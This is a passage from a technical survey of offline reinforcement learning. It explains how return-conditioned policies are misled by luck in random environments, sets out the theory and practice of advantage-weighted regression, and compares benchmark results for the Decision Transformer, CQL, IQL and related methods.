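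Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, even in a random environment. Both sides of the equation also equal the new policy's χ² divergence from the behaviour policy, which measures how far the policy has moved. A developer could therefore detect a useless update by comparing the two policies, without running new trials. This is an advantage over a critic, which may be badly wrong without any visible sign. But the analysis mostly does not cover finite data or imperfect networks, and it requires the definition of success to match what the designer wants.

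### When the high return was luck

Graded returns can break that last requirement. Suppose a safe action always pays 0.6, and a gamble pays 1 or 0 with equal chance. The safe action is better on average, 0.6 against 0.5. The log contains both actions equally often. By Bayes' rule, a request for 1 gives

P(gamble | 1) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The policy gambles every time and averages 0.5, which is worse than the 0.55 behaviour cloning would get from the same log. If asked for 0.6, it always takes the safe action. More data would change neither result. The network has correctly learned that every episode that returned 1 was a gamble, but not how many gambles returned 0. Filtered behaviour cloning makes the same mistake if it keeps only the top quarter of episodes, since all of those are winning gambles.

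Rawat describes the general problem as a preference for actions with a high upper tail instead of a high expectation. One can soften it by conditioning on a range of returns, or by what Russo calls a faithful binary label. To make this label, one scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and marks each episode a success with probability equal to its return. The success rate then equals the average return, so the guarantee applies. For the safe action and the gamble, the options compare as follows:

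| What the policy copies | Probability of the safe action | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 50% | 0.550 |
| Episodes with a return of 1 | 0% | 0.500 |
| Episodes with a return of 0.6 | 100% | 0.600 |
| Episodes with a return above 0.5 | 67% | 0.567 |
| Successes under the faithful label | 55% | 0.555 |

The faithful label can't make the policy worse, but here it closes only 9% of the gap to the best policy. A moderate threshold does better because it separates the actions more sharply, but a threshold above 0.6 would make the policy worse. Russo found the same pattern in a simulated choice among 100 options, one of them reliably good and the rest mediocre and volatile. Raising the threshold improved the policy at first, but beyond some point the policy began to select the volatile options and became worse than the one that produced the data.

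Asking for the best achievable average return can still produce a bad policy. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) describe a task with a safe action that always returns 1 and a gamble that sometimes returns 1 but averages −2.5. The best achievable average is 1, but a third of the logged episodes with that return came from the gamble. A policy trained on these logs and asked for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. They point out that the most common benchmarks hide this weakness because simulated robots and Atari games are nearly deterministic.

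### A case that no target repairs

In the first example, the operator could have found the right target by trying all three returns in the log. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a case where trying every return in the log doesn't work. A good action gives a return of 1 with probability 1 − ε, a bad action does so with probability ε, and both otherwise give 0. The behaviour policy chooses the good action only a fraction ε of the time.

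Take ε = 0.1. A request for 1 gives the good action a probability of

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 1/2

because a logged success is equally likely to be a rare good choice or a lucky bad one. The policy averages 0.5, although always choosing the good action would average 0.9. The only other return in the log is 0, and a request for 0 reduces the good action's probability to about 1%.

As Russo's result implies, asking for a return of 1 still gives a large improvement over the log's average of 0.18. But making the environment less random does not by itself close the gap. With ε = 0.01, the good action works 99% of the time, yet the policy still chooses it only half the time because the log now contains so few good choices. To close the gap, randomness has to be small compared with how often the requested return occurs.

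Brandfonbrener and colleagues make this precise in their Theorem 1. Let an episode have H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and let f(s) be the return requested in state s. They assume:

- Return coverage: from every starting state, at least a fraction α of the behaviour policy's episodes achieve the requested return, with α above 0.
- Near-determinism: at every step, the reward and next state follow a fixed function of the state and action, except with probability at most ε. The starting state may be random.
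- Consistent target: the request falls by exactly the reward received, so f(s) = f(s′) + r.

Then, for the ideal policy above,

average requested return − average return obtained ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

The 1/α comes from selecting episodes by their outcome. If only a fraction α of episodes achieved the requested return, a lucky event can be up to 1/α times as common among those episodes as in the environment. One factor of H is the number of steps at which luck can affect the outcome, and the other is the most return an episode can lose as a result.

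For H = 10, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 on a scale of 0 to 10. If α is 0.01 instead, the bound is 10.2, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 10. In the case with the rare good action, α is 2ε(1 − ε), so ε/α stays near 1/2 however small ε becomes.

The theorem guarantees that the agent gets roughly the return the operator requests. This makes the agent more predictable but doesn't ensure that the request is a good one. In a fully deterministic environment, the policy is exactly optimal if the operator requests the best achievable return and the log contains it, but someone has to know that return in advance.

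### What dynamic programming assumes instead

Dynamic programming refers to methods built on Bellman backups. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare their result with a guarantee for a pessimistic actor-critic algorithm, which requires neither near-determinism nor a target. In the earlier example, a critic would average the outcomes of each action, learn a value of 0.6 for the safe action and 0.5 for the gamble, and so correctly favor the safe action.

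Its data requirement is also weaker, because the log must cover the states and actions that the optimal policy would visit, but these may come from different episodes. The guarantee therefore has no term corresponding to the return coverage α.

In exchange, the guarantee for dynamic programming assumes two things about the critic's network. Realisability means that the network can represent value functions that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation. Bellman completeness means that the network can also nearly represent the result of a backup of any value function it can represent. The example with two states and one weight satisfies realisability but not Bellman completeness. Setting w = 0 gives the true values, but a backup from w = 1 raises the first state's value to 1.98 while the second's stays at or below 2, and no single weight fits both values.

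Return conditioning only needs a network that can fit the action frequencies in the log, but it requires stronger assumptions about the environment and the data than dynamic programming, which requires more of the critic. A designer can often judge whether an environment is nearly deterministic, or count how many logged episodes reached a given return, but it is much harder to check whether the critic satisfies Bellman completeness.

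The guarantees don't show which approach needs less data. The error bound for return conditioning shrinks with the fourth root of the dataset's size. The actor-critic algorithm's bound shrinks with the square root in a version that nobody can compute efficiently, and with the fifth root in a practical version. It is unclear whether the fourth-root and fifth-root rates could be improved.

### Requests for returns outside the data

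If no logged episode achieved return g from state s, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the network's action depends on how it extrapolates.

Chen and colleagues tested this by varying the requested return over a wide range. Requested and obtained returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly in *Pong* and on two simulated robots. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the model responded usefully to some requests above the best return in the log. Chen and colleagues conclude only that the model can sometimes extrapolate. The outcome was also fairly benign in a navigation task, where Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a network given a request outside the data fell back on the behaviour policy.

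A request can also become impossible during an episode. Suppose the robot's operator requests 8 at the dock, and a passer-by then pushes the robot into the courtyard. The request is now 10, but the best return from the courtyard is 8. Srivastava and colleagues found a related problem in a simulated lunar lander, where negative rewards could raise the request above any achievable return. During evaluation, they capped the request at an estimate of the environment's maximum return. Such a cap removes requests that no state could satisfy, but it would probably not change the robot's request, because 10 is achievable from the lobby.

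An agent that can still collect data may benefit from requests for high returns. Srivastava and colleagues drew each new request at random from the range between the average return of the best recent episodes and one standard deviation above it. An episode that missed its requested return still entered the training data if it was good enough, labelled with the return it had achieved. An agent trained on a fixed log can't be corrected this way because it collects no new episodes. Their agent also kept only its best episodes, so by the end of training it might not reliably produce low returns on request.

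### Repeating the procedure in a random environment

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows that repeated rounds of data collection and training do not always remove the remaining errors. Its example has one decision, two actions and two goals. Each action reaches its own goal with some probability, say 0.6, and otherwise reaches the other goal. The agent is given each goal half the time, and the best policy always picks the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time.

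Upside-down training relabels every episode with the goal it reached. After one round, whether it started from random choice or the optimal policy, the agent picks the matching action only 60% of the time. Its success rate is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, and further rounds don't change it. Training therefore makes the optimal policy worse, and more data would not help. If each action always reached its own goal, the same procedure would find the optimal policy.

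Nothing here grows without limit, although the paper's title mentions divergence. The policy settles immediately on the wrong behaviour, and repeated runs would give nearly the same result, so training is stable by the usual tests.

Russo's guarantee that copying successes never hurts is consistent with this example, because it applies to a policy with one fixed goal. Relabelling pools the episodes that the agent collected for both goals, so each round starts again from the agent's average behaviour across them, which here gives each action a 50% probability. If the agent practised one goal and copied only its successes, the odds of the matching action would grow by a factor of 1.5 each round. Its probability would rise from 50% to 60%, 69% and 77%, and to about 98% after ten rounds. Russo credits *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) with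 noting the improvement for a single goal.

A successor paper, *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), proves that the repeated procedure is nearly optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. From the second round on, however, a tiny change in the environment's probabilities can change the policy abruptly. Near a deterministic environment the success rate still changes smoothly, but in one of the paper's random environments it jumps as well. Mixing some uniformly random choice into each updated policy removes the special conditions that the continuity proof otherwise needs. The results cover small, finite environments with unlimited data. The Decision Transformer corresponds to a single round, so it avoids the problems caused by repetition, but lucky outcomes can still mislead it.

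### Separating luck from choice

Schmidhuber recommended the simple procedure only for deterministic environments and suggested using expected returns elsewhere. Paster and colleagues developed a method that uses expected returns. They prove that an agent can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome would not change the probabilities of the environment's responses. A return of 1 in the first gambling example fails this test, because the gamble always wins in episodes with that return.

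Their method, ESPER, has three stages. The first sorts episodes into clusters, using a network trained to make the cluster label useful for predicting the agent's actions but not for helping a second network predict what the environment does next. The second stage computes the average return of each cluster, and the third trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy with these averages as labels. In the example of the safe action and the gamble, one cluster would ideally contain all the safe episodes and the other all the gambles, whether won or lost. Their labels would be 0.6 and 0.5, so requesting the highest label would select the safe action.

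Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with ordinary return conditioning and with CQL, the pessimistic critic, on three random tasks. The scores are the best that each method achieved, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible average:

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *Connect Four* against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
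| *2048*, a sliding-tile puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The ESPER experiments used only three seeds and tasks designed to expose the problem, so they don't show how often luck matters in practice. They do show that a method without bootstrapping can handle randomness. ESPER is more complicated as a result, because its clustering stage trains two networks against each other. Its average returns are also value estimates fitted to observed returns, so ESPER brings back a critic, although one with Monte Carlo targets.

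Wang and colleagues list two later fixes. One separates the parts of an outcome that the agent controls from those it doesn't, and the other conditions on advantages instead of returns. *Value-Guided Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) goes further by adding a bootstrapped critic, which gives logged actions with higher advantages more weight in training. At run time, the model proposes actions under several requested returns, and the critic chooses among them. This lets the agent prefer an action that is good on average to one that was merely lucky, but it brings back the critic that return conditioning had removed, along with target networks and paired value estimates.

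## How does weighted regression improve a policy?

Weighted regression trains a policy to copy every logged action but gives the better ones more weight, so unlike return conditioning, it needs no target return. The weights come from an optimisation problem with an exact solution.

### Deriving the weights

Peng and colleagues start from the gain that a new policy π makes over the behaviour policy β, which equals the sum of the advantages of the actions that π takes along the way. In the robot's corridor, the advantage of +1 for turning left is exactly what the dock's value gains if the robot always turns left. These advantages have to be summed over the states that the new policy visits, whereas the log contains the states that the old one visited. The two sets of states roughly agree only if the policies are similar. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) therefore maximises the expected advantage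 minus a penalty for moving away from the behaviour policy. In each state it maximises

Σ π(a | s) A(s, a) − b · Σ π(a | s) log[ π(a | s) / β(a | s) ]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The temperature b sets the price of separation. At the maximum, A(s, a) − b log[ π(a | s) / β(a | s) ] has to be the same for every action, since otherwise shifting some probability from one action to another would help. Solving for π gives

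π*(a | s) = β(a | s) · exp(A(s, a) / b) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. As with return conditioning, an action that never appears in the data keeps a probability of 0.

Supervised learning can fit this policy because the log already contains each action with frequency β. The network only has to maximise the log-probability of the logged actions, each multiplied by exp(A/b):

L(π) = − Σ exp(A(s, a) / b) · log π(a | s), summed over all logged steps

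In the corridor, the robot turns left 55% of the time at temperature b = 10, which is close to plain copying. It turns left 88% of the time at b = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at b = 0.25. Lowering the temperature thus moves the policy toward always choosing the best logged action, provided the advantages are right.

The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and add its episodes to a buffer of recent experience.
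2. Fit V(s) to the returns in the buffer by minimising squared error.
3. Compute each action's advantage as its return minus V(s), and fit the policy with the weighted loss.

A fixed log, if there is one, replaces the buffer and removes the need for step 1. Otherwise the buffer acts as the behaviour policy, so its size limits how fast the policy can change. Peng and colleagues tried buffers of 5,000 to 500,000 steps. Small buffers could make training unstable, and large ones made it steadier but sometimes slower.

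Subtracting V(s) changes how much weight states get relative to each other, but not the choice within a state, because it divides the weight of every action there by the same factor. On a trip through the lobby, the return is 8 from the dock and 10 from the lobby. Without the subtraction, at b = 1, the last move would get 7.4 times the weight of the first, although the robot had no choice in either place. A network with limited capacity would then use most of it on states near the reward. Removing V noticeably lowered AWR's scores.

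Exponential weights can also become very large. Peng and colleagues used b = 0.05, at which an advantage of 1 gives a weight of about 485 million. A few such steps would dominate the loss and could make the gradients explode, so the algorithm caps every weight at 20. The cap takes effect at an advantage of 0.15, above which good and excellent actions get the same weight.

### Luck in the weights

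Suppose b is 0.25 in the earlier example, where the safe action returns 0.6 and the gamble returns 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the weights use observed returns, each safe action gets a weight of exp(0.6/0.25) = 11.0. A gamble gets 54.6 if it wins and 1 if it loses, an average of 27.8. (Subtracting the state's value of 0.55 would divide all these weights by 9 and leave their ratios unchanged.) If a critic first averages the gamble's outcomes to 0.5, every gamble gets exp(0.5/0.25) = 7.4 instead.

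| Source of the weights | Safe action's weight | Gamble's average weight | Probability of the safe action | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed returns | 11.0 | 27.8 | 28% | 0.528 |
| Critic that averages over luck | 11.0 | 7.4 | 60% | 0.560 |

Plain copying would average 0.550, so weighting by observed returns makes the policy worse. This happens because the exponential function adds far more weight for a win than it removes for a loss. Lowering the temperature increases the error and moves the policy towards always gambling. With the critic's weights, a lower temperature moves the policy towards always choosing the safe action. Raising the temperature above about 1.2 would make observed returns favour the safe action too, but only slightly, with a probability of 50.5% at b = 2.

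Peng and colleagues acknowledge a related bias from putting a single observed return inside the exponent, but report that their algorithm still worked well. Their simulated robots are nearly deterministic, so luck could bias the results very little.

The critic that corrects the weights has to be a Q-function, which estimates each action's average return separately. A state value V doesn't work because it subtracts the same amount from the returns of the win, the loss and the safe action. The critic doesn't have to bootstrap, since a network that fits Q to observed returns by ordinary regression would learn the averages, 0.6 and 0.5, from enough data.

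A bootstrapped critic can still leave luck in the weights. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) learns only a state value and estimates the advantage of an action as V(s′) − V(s), the rise in value from one state to the next. According to the paper, this estimate is biased in a random environment because it credits the action with whatever transition followed. If the gamble led to a state worth either 1 or 0, the estimate would again give it an average weight of 27.8.

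### Three sources of advantages

Algorithms with nearly the same weighted loss can thus learn quite different things, depending on where their advantages come from:

- Monte Carlo weights use the return that followed each action. This is the only design that avoids bootstrapping altogether. AWR belongs here only in its simplest form, because the published version's TD(λ) bootstraps, though with λ = 0.95 the value estimate it uses lies about 20 steps ahead on average.
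- One-step methods learn the Q-function of the behaviour policy, usually with the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the log records next. They then improve the policy once. The critic bootstraps, but it evaluates the policy that produced its data, so the off-policy part of the deadly triad is largely absent.
- Iterated methods train the critic towards the values of a better policy and use regression only for policy extraction. IQL and AWAC work this way. So does critic-regularised regression (CRR), which Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *Q-Value Weighted Regression*, describe as AWAC with a critic that predicts a distribution of returns and with other choices of weight. One common choice gives a weight of 1 to actions with a positive advantage and 0 to the rest.

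One-step and iterated critics rank actions differently when an action is the best choice only if later actions improve too. Suppose the robot's dock had a side door with a guaranteed return of 7.5. The corridor is worth 7 from the dock if the robot keeps tossing a coin there, but 8 if it always turns left. A critic for the behaviour policy therefore ranks the side door higher. A critic trained towards the best policy ranks the corridor higher, and the robot gets 8.

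Kostrikov and colleagues show the same effect in a small U-shaped maze. Their log contained one optimal episode and 99 episodes of random moves, and a quarter of all moves sent the agent to a random place. A critic for this mostly random behaviour gave almost no value to places far from the goal, and the policy extracted from it was poor. IQL's values and policy were both close to optimal.

Their benchmark scores suggest that this matters on some tasks and hardly at all on others. On nine walking and running tasks, a one-step method scored a total of 685 and IQL scored 692. On six ant-maze tasks, the one-step method scored 125 out of 600 and IQL scored 378. In these tasks, a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal, and the logs for the larger mazes contain few or no good complete routes. AWAC also iterates its critic but scored only 108 in the mazes, so training towards a better policy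 isn't enough on its own.

### When each state appears only once

Peng and colleagues conceded that AWR needs more experience than the best value-based algorithms. Kozakowski and colleagues traced part of the problem to the weighted loss. If every state appears in the buffer only once, as is almost always the case with camera images or joint angles, the loss has one term per state, which is a positive weight times the log-probability of the action taken. Whatever the weight, that term is largest when the action has a probability of 1. If the corridor appeared once in the log, with a right turn, the robot would learn always to turn right there, despite the turn's low weight of 0.37. Kozakowski and colleagues prove that when no state repeats, AWR reduces to copying the buffer.

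Networks avoid this in practice to the extent that they treat similar states alike, so that a well-rewarded action in one state competes with a badly rewarded action in a neighbouring one. To test how much this helps, Kozakowski and colleagues built a game with a row of N bits. The player flips one bit per turn for five turns, gaining 1 point for turning a 0 into a 1 and losing 1 for turning a 1 into a 0. With only 10,000 steps of experience, AWR's performance began to deteriorate at N = 8, and with 20 to 30 bits it struggled to gain even one point.

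Their remedy, Q-value weighted regression (QWR), learns a Q-function, samples several actions in each state from the policy that collected the data, and weights each by its estimated advantage. The network then sees good and bad actions side by side in the same state. QWR still played the game well with 30 bits. On simulated robots, the median returns after 100,000 and 1 million steps were:

| Robot | AWR, 100,000 | QWR, 100,000 | SAC, 100,000 | AWR, 1 million | QWR, 1 million | SAC, 1 million |
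|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0 | 2,323 | 5,492 | 2,506 | 4,511 | 10,433 |
| Walker | 67 | 1,301 | 493 | 1,668 | 4,558 | 4,146 |
| Hopper | 110 | 1,758 | 1,197 | 1,533 | 3,359 | 3,167 |
| Humanoid | 500 | 511 | 645 | 639 | 5,675 | 5,376 |

AWR's main disadvantage against Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the value-based algorithm from the divergence counts above, is that it is slower. In Peng and colleagues' own final results, AWR roughly equalled SAC on the half-cheetah and the walker and beat it on the hopper, but scored only 4,996 on the humanoid against SAC's 8,048.

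Although QWR's critic bootstraps towards a better policy, much of the method's gain on the half-cheetah and the walker seems to come from comparing several actions in each state. A variant whose critic only evaluated the behaviour policy still scored 1,691 on the half-cheetah and 1,052 on the walker after 100,000 steps. This comparison still needs a critic, because the log has no returns for actions that nobody took.

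### The extraction step as a bottleneck

When a hybrid method performs poorly, it is natural to suspect the bootstrapped critic. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* by training the critic first, without any influence from the policy, and then extracting policies from it in different ways. Aviral Kumar and Sergey Levine co-wrote both this paper and AWR.

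They compared three extraction methods. AWR was one. Another, DDPG+BC, adjusts the policy's action in the direction that raises Q, with a behaviour-cloning term that keeps it near the data:

maximise Q(s, μ(s)) + c · log π(a_data | s)

where μ(s) is the policy's average action and c the strength of the cloning term. The remaining method clones the behaviour policy, samples several actions from it at run time and takes the one with the highest Q. Park and colleagues used eight environments with two kinds of critic each, and varied the amount of data for the critic and for the policy separately. They tuned each extraction method for each combination and ran eight seeds, 15,488 runs in all. DDPG+BC did at least as well as AWR in 15 of the 16 settings. A selection of the scores, averaged over all amounts of data, shows how much the gap varied:

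| Task and critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data, one-step | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Kitchen, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper, IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Large ant maze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large ant maze, one-step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot arm seen through a camera, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

AWR was clearly ahead only on the robot arm. It trailed DDPG+BC most on exploratory data, where most logged actions are poor for the task. Park and colleagues offer three explanations. First, AWR's actions stay within the range the logged actions span, while DDPG+BC can follow the critic somewhat beyond it. Second, a few large weights leave AWR with few effective examples, and on a small ant-maze dataset a low temperature caused severe overfitting. Third, every weight is positive, so a flexible network can memorise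 all the logged actions, which is the problem Kozakowski and colleagues had proved for unique states.

They advise, "Do not use value-weighted behavior cloning". The experiments support this when actions are continuous and the critic is reasonably good. AWR can't go beyond the logged range of actions, but that would matter much less with a few discrete actions, as in the robot's corridor. DDPG+BC also relies more on the critic, because it uses Q at actions the log may not contain, where errors in Q can push the policy toward worse actions.

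Value learning still matters. Extraction often mattered more than the choice of critic, but the large ant maze was the exception. There the one-step critic scored 0 with every extraction method, so better extraction would not have helped. The maze is also the task in this group where good behaviour depends most on long plans and rare rewards.

Park and colleagues found a further limit outside both steps. They let agents trained offline keep learning online in six tasks and compared the agents' actions with an expert's. In many of the tasks, the actions became more accurate in the states the agents visited but stayed about as accurate in the logged states. Much of the remaining error therefore came from unfamiliar states.

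AWR's cautious updates can also limit performance during online learning. *SMAC* (de Lara and Shkurti, 2026) took agents from four offline methods and continued training them on six tasks. With AWR, several agents avoided the sudden drop in performance that SAC caused, but their learning curves were generally lower. The results for regret, the average shortfall from the best reward seen, were more even, with AWR lower in 11 of the 24 comparisons with SAC. For an agent trained with TD3+BC on the hopper, regret was 552 with AWR and 3,213 with SAC, while for an agent prepared specifically for SAC on the kitchen tasks, it was 341 with AWR and 131 with SAC.

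### What newer methods use

Many recent robot policies produce an action by transforming random noise over several steps, a technique called flow matching. Improving such a policy with the critic's gradient means differentiating through all the steps, which takes a lot of computation and can be unstable. A weighted loss avoids this. *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a trade-off between simple implementation and efficient extraction. It adds that one popular compromise, compressing the steps into one to make the gradient easier to compute, needs careful tuning.

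Weighted regression therefore remains in use, often in altered form. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which trained a prizewinning garment-folding robot, applies the weights by sampling, so training rarely loads video frames with low advantages. It clips advantages to between −2 and 2, so the best frames appear at most 55 times as often as the worst. *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026) weights fresh actions from the current policy instead of logged ones. *OGPO* (2026) keeps a bootstrapped critic but updates the policy in the style of PPO, a policy-gradient method that can make bad actions less likely as well as good ones more likely.

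The method of Mao and colleagues still uses exponential weights, but it first uses the critic to move each logged action a short distance towards a higher value, then copies the improved action. This loosens AWR's restriction to the logged range. The method scored 442 in the ant mazes against IQL's 392, but its critic also differs from IQL's, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the extraction step.

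Like Park and colleagues, Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, gave every extraction method the same critic. They used an IQL critic and tested the methods on 26 simulated manipulation tasks, with ten seeds. Earlier supervised methods, whether they weighted, filtered or conditioned on advantages, did poorly compared with strong actor-critic extraction, especially on the longer tasks. The conditioned policies' actions depended only weakly on the advantage given as input. Changing that input altered the actions less than half as much as changing the random noise did.

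The paper's own method, Advantage Guidance, is also supervised, and it outperformed both groups. It samples several extra actions for each logged state and labels them with the critic's advantages, so it can compare actions in the same state, which a log with one action per state doesn't allow. It trains one network to copy the data and another to learn how the action should change with the advantage. At run time it takes the difference between the changes for a high and a low advantage and moves the copied action in that direction. In theory this produces β(a | s) · exp(A/b), the same policy that AWR is designed to fit. AWR therefore seems to do worse in these comparisons mainly because of how it fits that policy from the log, and a supervised loss can do much better if a bootstrapped critic supplies the labels.

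## Are supervised methods more stable in experiments?

A supervised loss has fixed targets, so it can't set off the feedback that makes critics diverge. Testing directly whether this makes training more stable would require running both kinds of method many times on the same data, counting the runs that diverge, measuring the spread of final scores across random seeds, and repeating this with other settings. Published comparisons usually report only an average final score and its spread over three to five seeds, which are too few to reliably reveal occasional failures. If a method collapsed in one run out of five on average, three runs would all succeed 51% of the time, and five runs 33% of the time.

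### The Decision Transformer against CQL

In 2021, Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with CQL, the pessimistic critic. For Atari they trained on 500,000 transitions, which was 1% of the experience a DQN agent had logged, and used three seeds. On their scale a random policy scores 0 and a professional gamer 100. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across seeds:

| Game | Decision Transformer | Behaviour cloning, same network | CQL |
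|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 138.9 ± 61.7 | 211.1 |
| *Qbert* | 15.4 ± 11.4 | 17.3 ± 14.7 | 104.2 |
| *Pong* | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 85.2 ± 20.0 | 111.9 |
| *Seaquest* | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.3 | 1.7 |

The Decision Transformer outscored CQL in two games, came close in *Pong* and scored far lower in *Qbert*. Chen and colleagues give no spread for CQL because they copied its scores from the paper that introduced it, so we can't tell which method was steadier. The supervised results do show that a loss with fixed targets can still produce agents with very uneven scores. In *Breakout* the Decision Transformer's standard deviation is more than a third of its average score, and in *Qbert* it is about three quarters.

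The other main test used D4RL, a standard collection of logs for offline reinforcement learning. It covered three simulated robots (a half-cheetah, a hopper and a walker), with three logs for each. The "medium" log comes from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" contains everything an agent experienced while training to that level, and "medium-expert" adds expert episodes to medium ones. A score of 100 matches expert performance. The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over the nine logs and CQL averaged 63.9, but the CQL scores were again copied from earlier work.

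Emmons and colleagues point out that the published CQL scores came from an older version of these logs, which had errors that the maintainers later fixed. They ran CQL on the corrected version with its authors' code, and it overtook the Decision Transformer. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, ran both methods themselves and got nearly the same gap:

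| Comparison on the nine robot logs | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, CQL scores copied | 74.7 | 63.9 |
| Emmons and colleagues, Decision Transformer scores copied | 74.7 | 80.6 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, both methods run | 77.5 | 83.6 |

Elsewhere, CQL was hard to reproduce. On the simulated kitchen tasks, Emmons and colleagues got an average of 18.9 using the original CQL code and settings, while the published average on the same version of the logs was 48.2. In the ant mazes, they got 11.4 against a published 50.6, though the versions of the data differed slightly. These gaps support the complaint that value-based results are difficult to replicate, and the spread across seeds within one paper would not reveal them.

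But the scores of behaviour cloning, which has no critic, can also depend heavily on who runs it. On the walker's medium-expert log, Chen and colleagues got a score of 37, while Emmons and colleagues, who had tuned the method carefully, got 108.

### Six algorithms and a ring of fire

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared two algorithms from each of three groups, with three seeds. The first group cloned either all the data or only the best episodes. The second conditioned on returns, using the Decision Transformer or RvS, the plain network of Emmons and colleagues. The third bootstrapped, using IQL or TD3+BC, an actor-critic method that adds a cloning term to keep its policy near the data.

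Their first task has a point moving around a plane with a goal region in the centre. The log contains 100 random walks of 400 steps each, which tend to drift towards the top right. Movement is deterministic, so luck in the environment plays no part. Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave the same kind of walk three different rewards:

- The dense reward is 1 inside the goal and falls off gradually with distance.
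- The sparse reward is 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere.
- The "ring of fire" reward is 1 inside the goal, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere.

The ring is larger than the goal, so a random walk that finds the goal usually spends more time in the ring. Suppose one walk spends 20 steps in the ring and 8 in the goal. Its return is −12, while a walk that enters neither has a return of 0, so the more useful walk has the lower return. An agent that crossed the ring in 5 steps and then stayed in the goal for 300 would earn 295, but a random walk is unlikely to do this.

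Neither return-conditioned method learned to get a positive return with the ring of fire. Both also did poorly with the sparse reward, though less badly, since any walk with a positive return must at least have reached the goal. Both performed well with the dense reward, but IQL did better. TD3+BC's training was unstable because the walks left parts of the plane uncovered.

The return-conditioned methods failed here because the data lacked the good complete episodes required by the coverage condition in the theorem discussed earlier. Their training may have been stable. TD3+BC had trouble with training itself, but IQL, the other value-based method, also bootstraps and trained well. The experiment therefore gives separate evidence about scores and about stability.

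On the D4RL logs, the two value-based methods beat cloning and return conditioning on most tasks, most clearly in the ant mazes. The exception was a task in which a simulated hand learned to turn a pen from 25 human demonstrations. On that task, TD3+BC was highly unstable, IQL roughly matched the return-conditioned methods, and the Decision Transformer did best. The value-based methods recovered with a log of 5,000 trajectories, but that log came from an expert policy instead of people, so its quality may have helped as much as its size.

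Bhargava and colleagues also trained on human demonstrations of the pen task, with CQL as the value-based method. CQL scored 72.5 with a standard deviation of 2.3, the Decision Transformer 78.4 with 4.1, and behaviour cloning 85.7 with 6.8. CQL had the lowest score and the smallest spread. This suggests that the instability on the 25 demonstrations was due more to TD3+BC than to bootstrapping in general, although five seeds are too few to be sure.

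For most algorithms, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried several values of one setting and reported only the best result, so a developer can't tell how much performance depends on that setting. An algorithm that worked at only one of three values would look the same as one that worked at all three. For the return-conditioned methods, this setting was the requested return, which an operator can change without retraining. For IQL it was the expectile, and for TD3+BC it was the balance between the critic and cloning; changing either requires retraining. In all these cases, finding the best value requires trying the agent out, which may be impossible if only the log is available.

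### Changing the rewards, the data and the task

Bhargava and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, with five seeds for each of the Decision Transformer, CQL and behaviour cloning. Besides the robot logs, they used mazes and Robomimic, a set of tasks in which a robot arm lifts and moves objects. The table gives average scores, with the typical standard deviation across seeds after ±:

| Data | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
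|---|---|---|---|
| Nine robot logs, original rewards | 77.5 ± 1.1 | 83.6 ± 0.5 | 38.7 ± 6.6 |
| Nine robot logs, all reward at the end | 76.6 ± 1.0 | 40.8 ± 7.9 | 38.7 ± 6.6 |
| Simulated humanoid | 43.2 ± 1.9 | 55.8 ± 0.8 | 17.0 ± 4.9 |
| Robot arm, machine-generated, dense rewards | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 35.2 ± 3.7 | 57.2 ± 6.0 |
| Robot arm, machine-generated, sparse rewards | 88.2 ± 1.6 | 30.0 ± 6.6 | 57.2 ± 6.0 |
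| Two-dimensional maze, dense rewards | 27.9 ± 6.9 | 49.6 ± 7.8 | not given |
| Two-dimensional maze, sparse rewards | 6.7 ± 5.9 | 19.9 ± 1.0 | not given |

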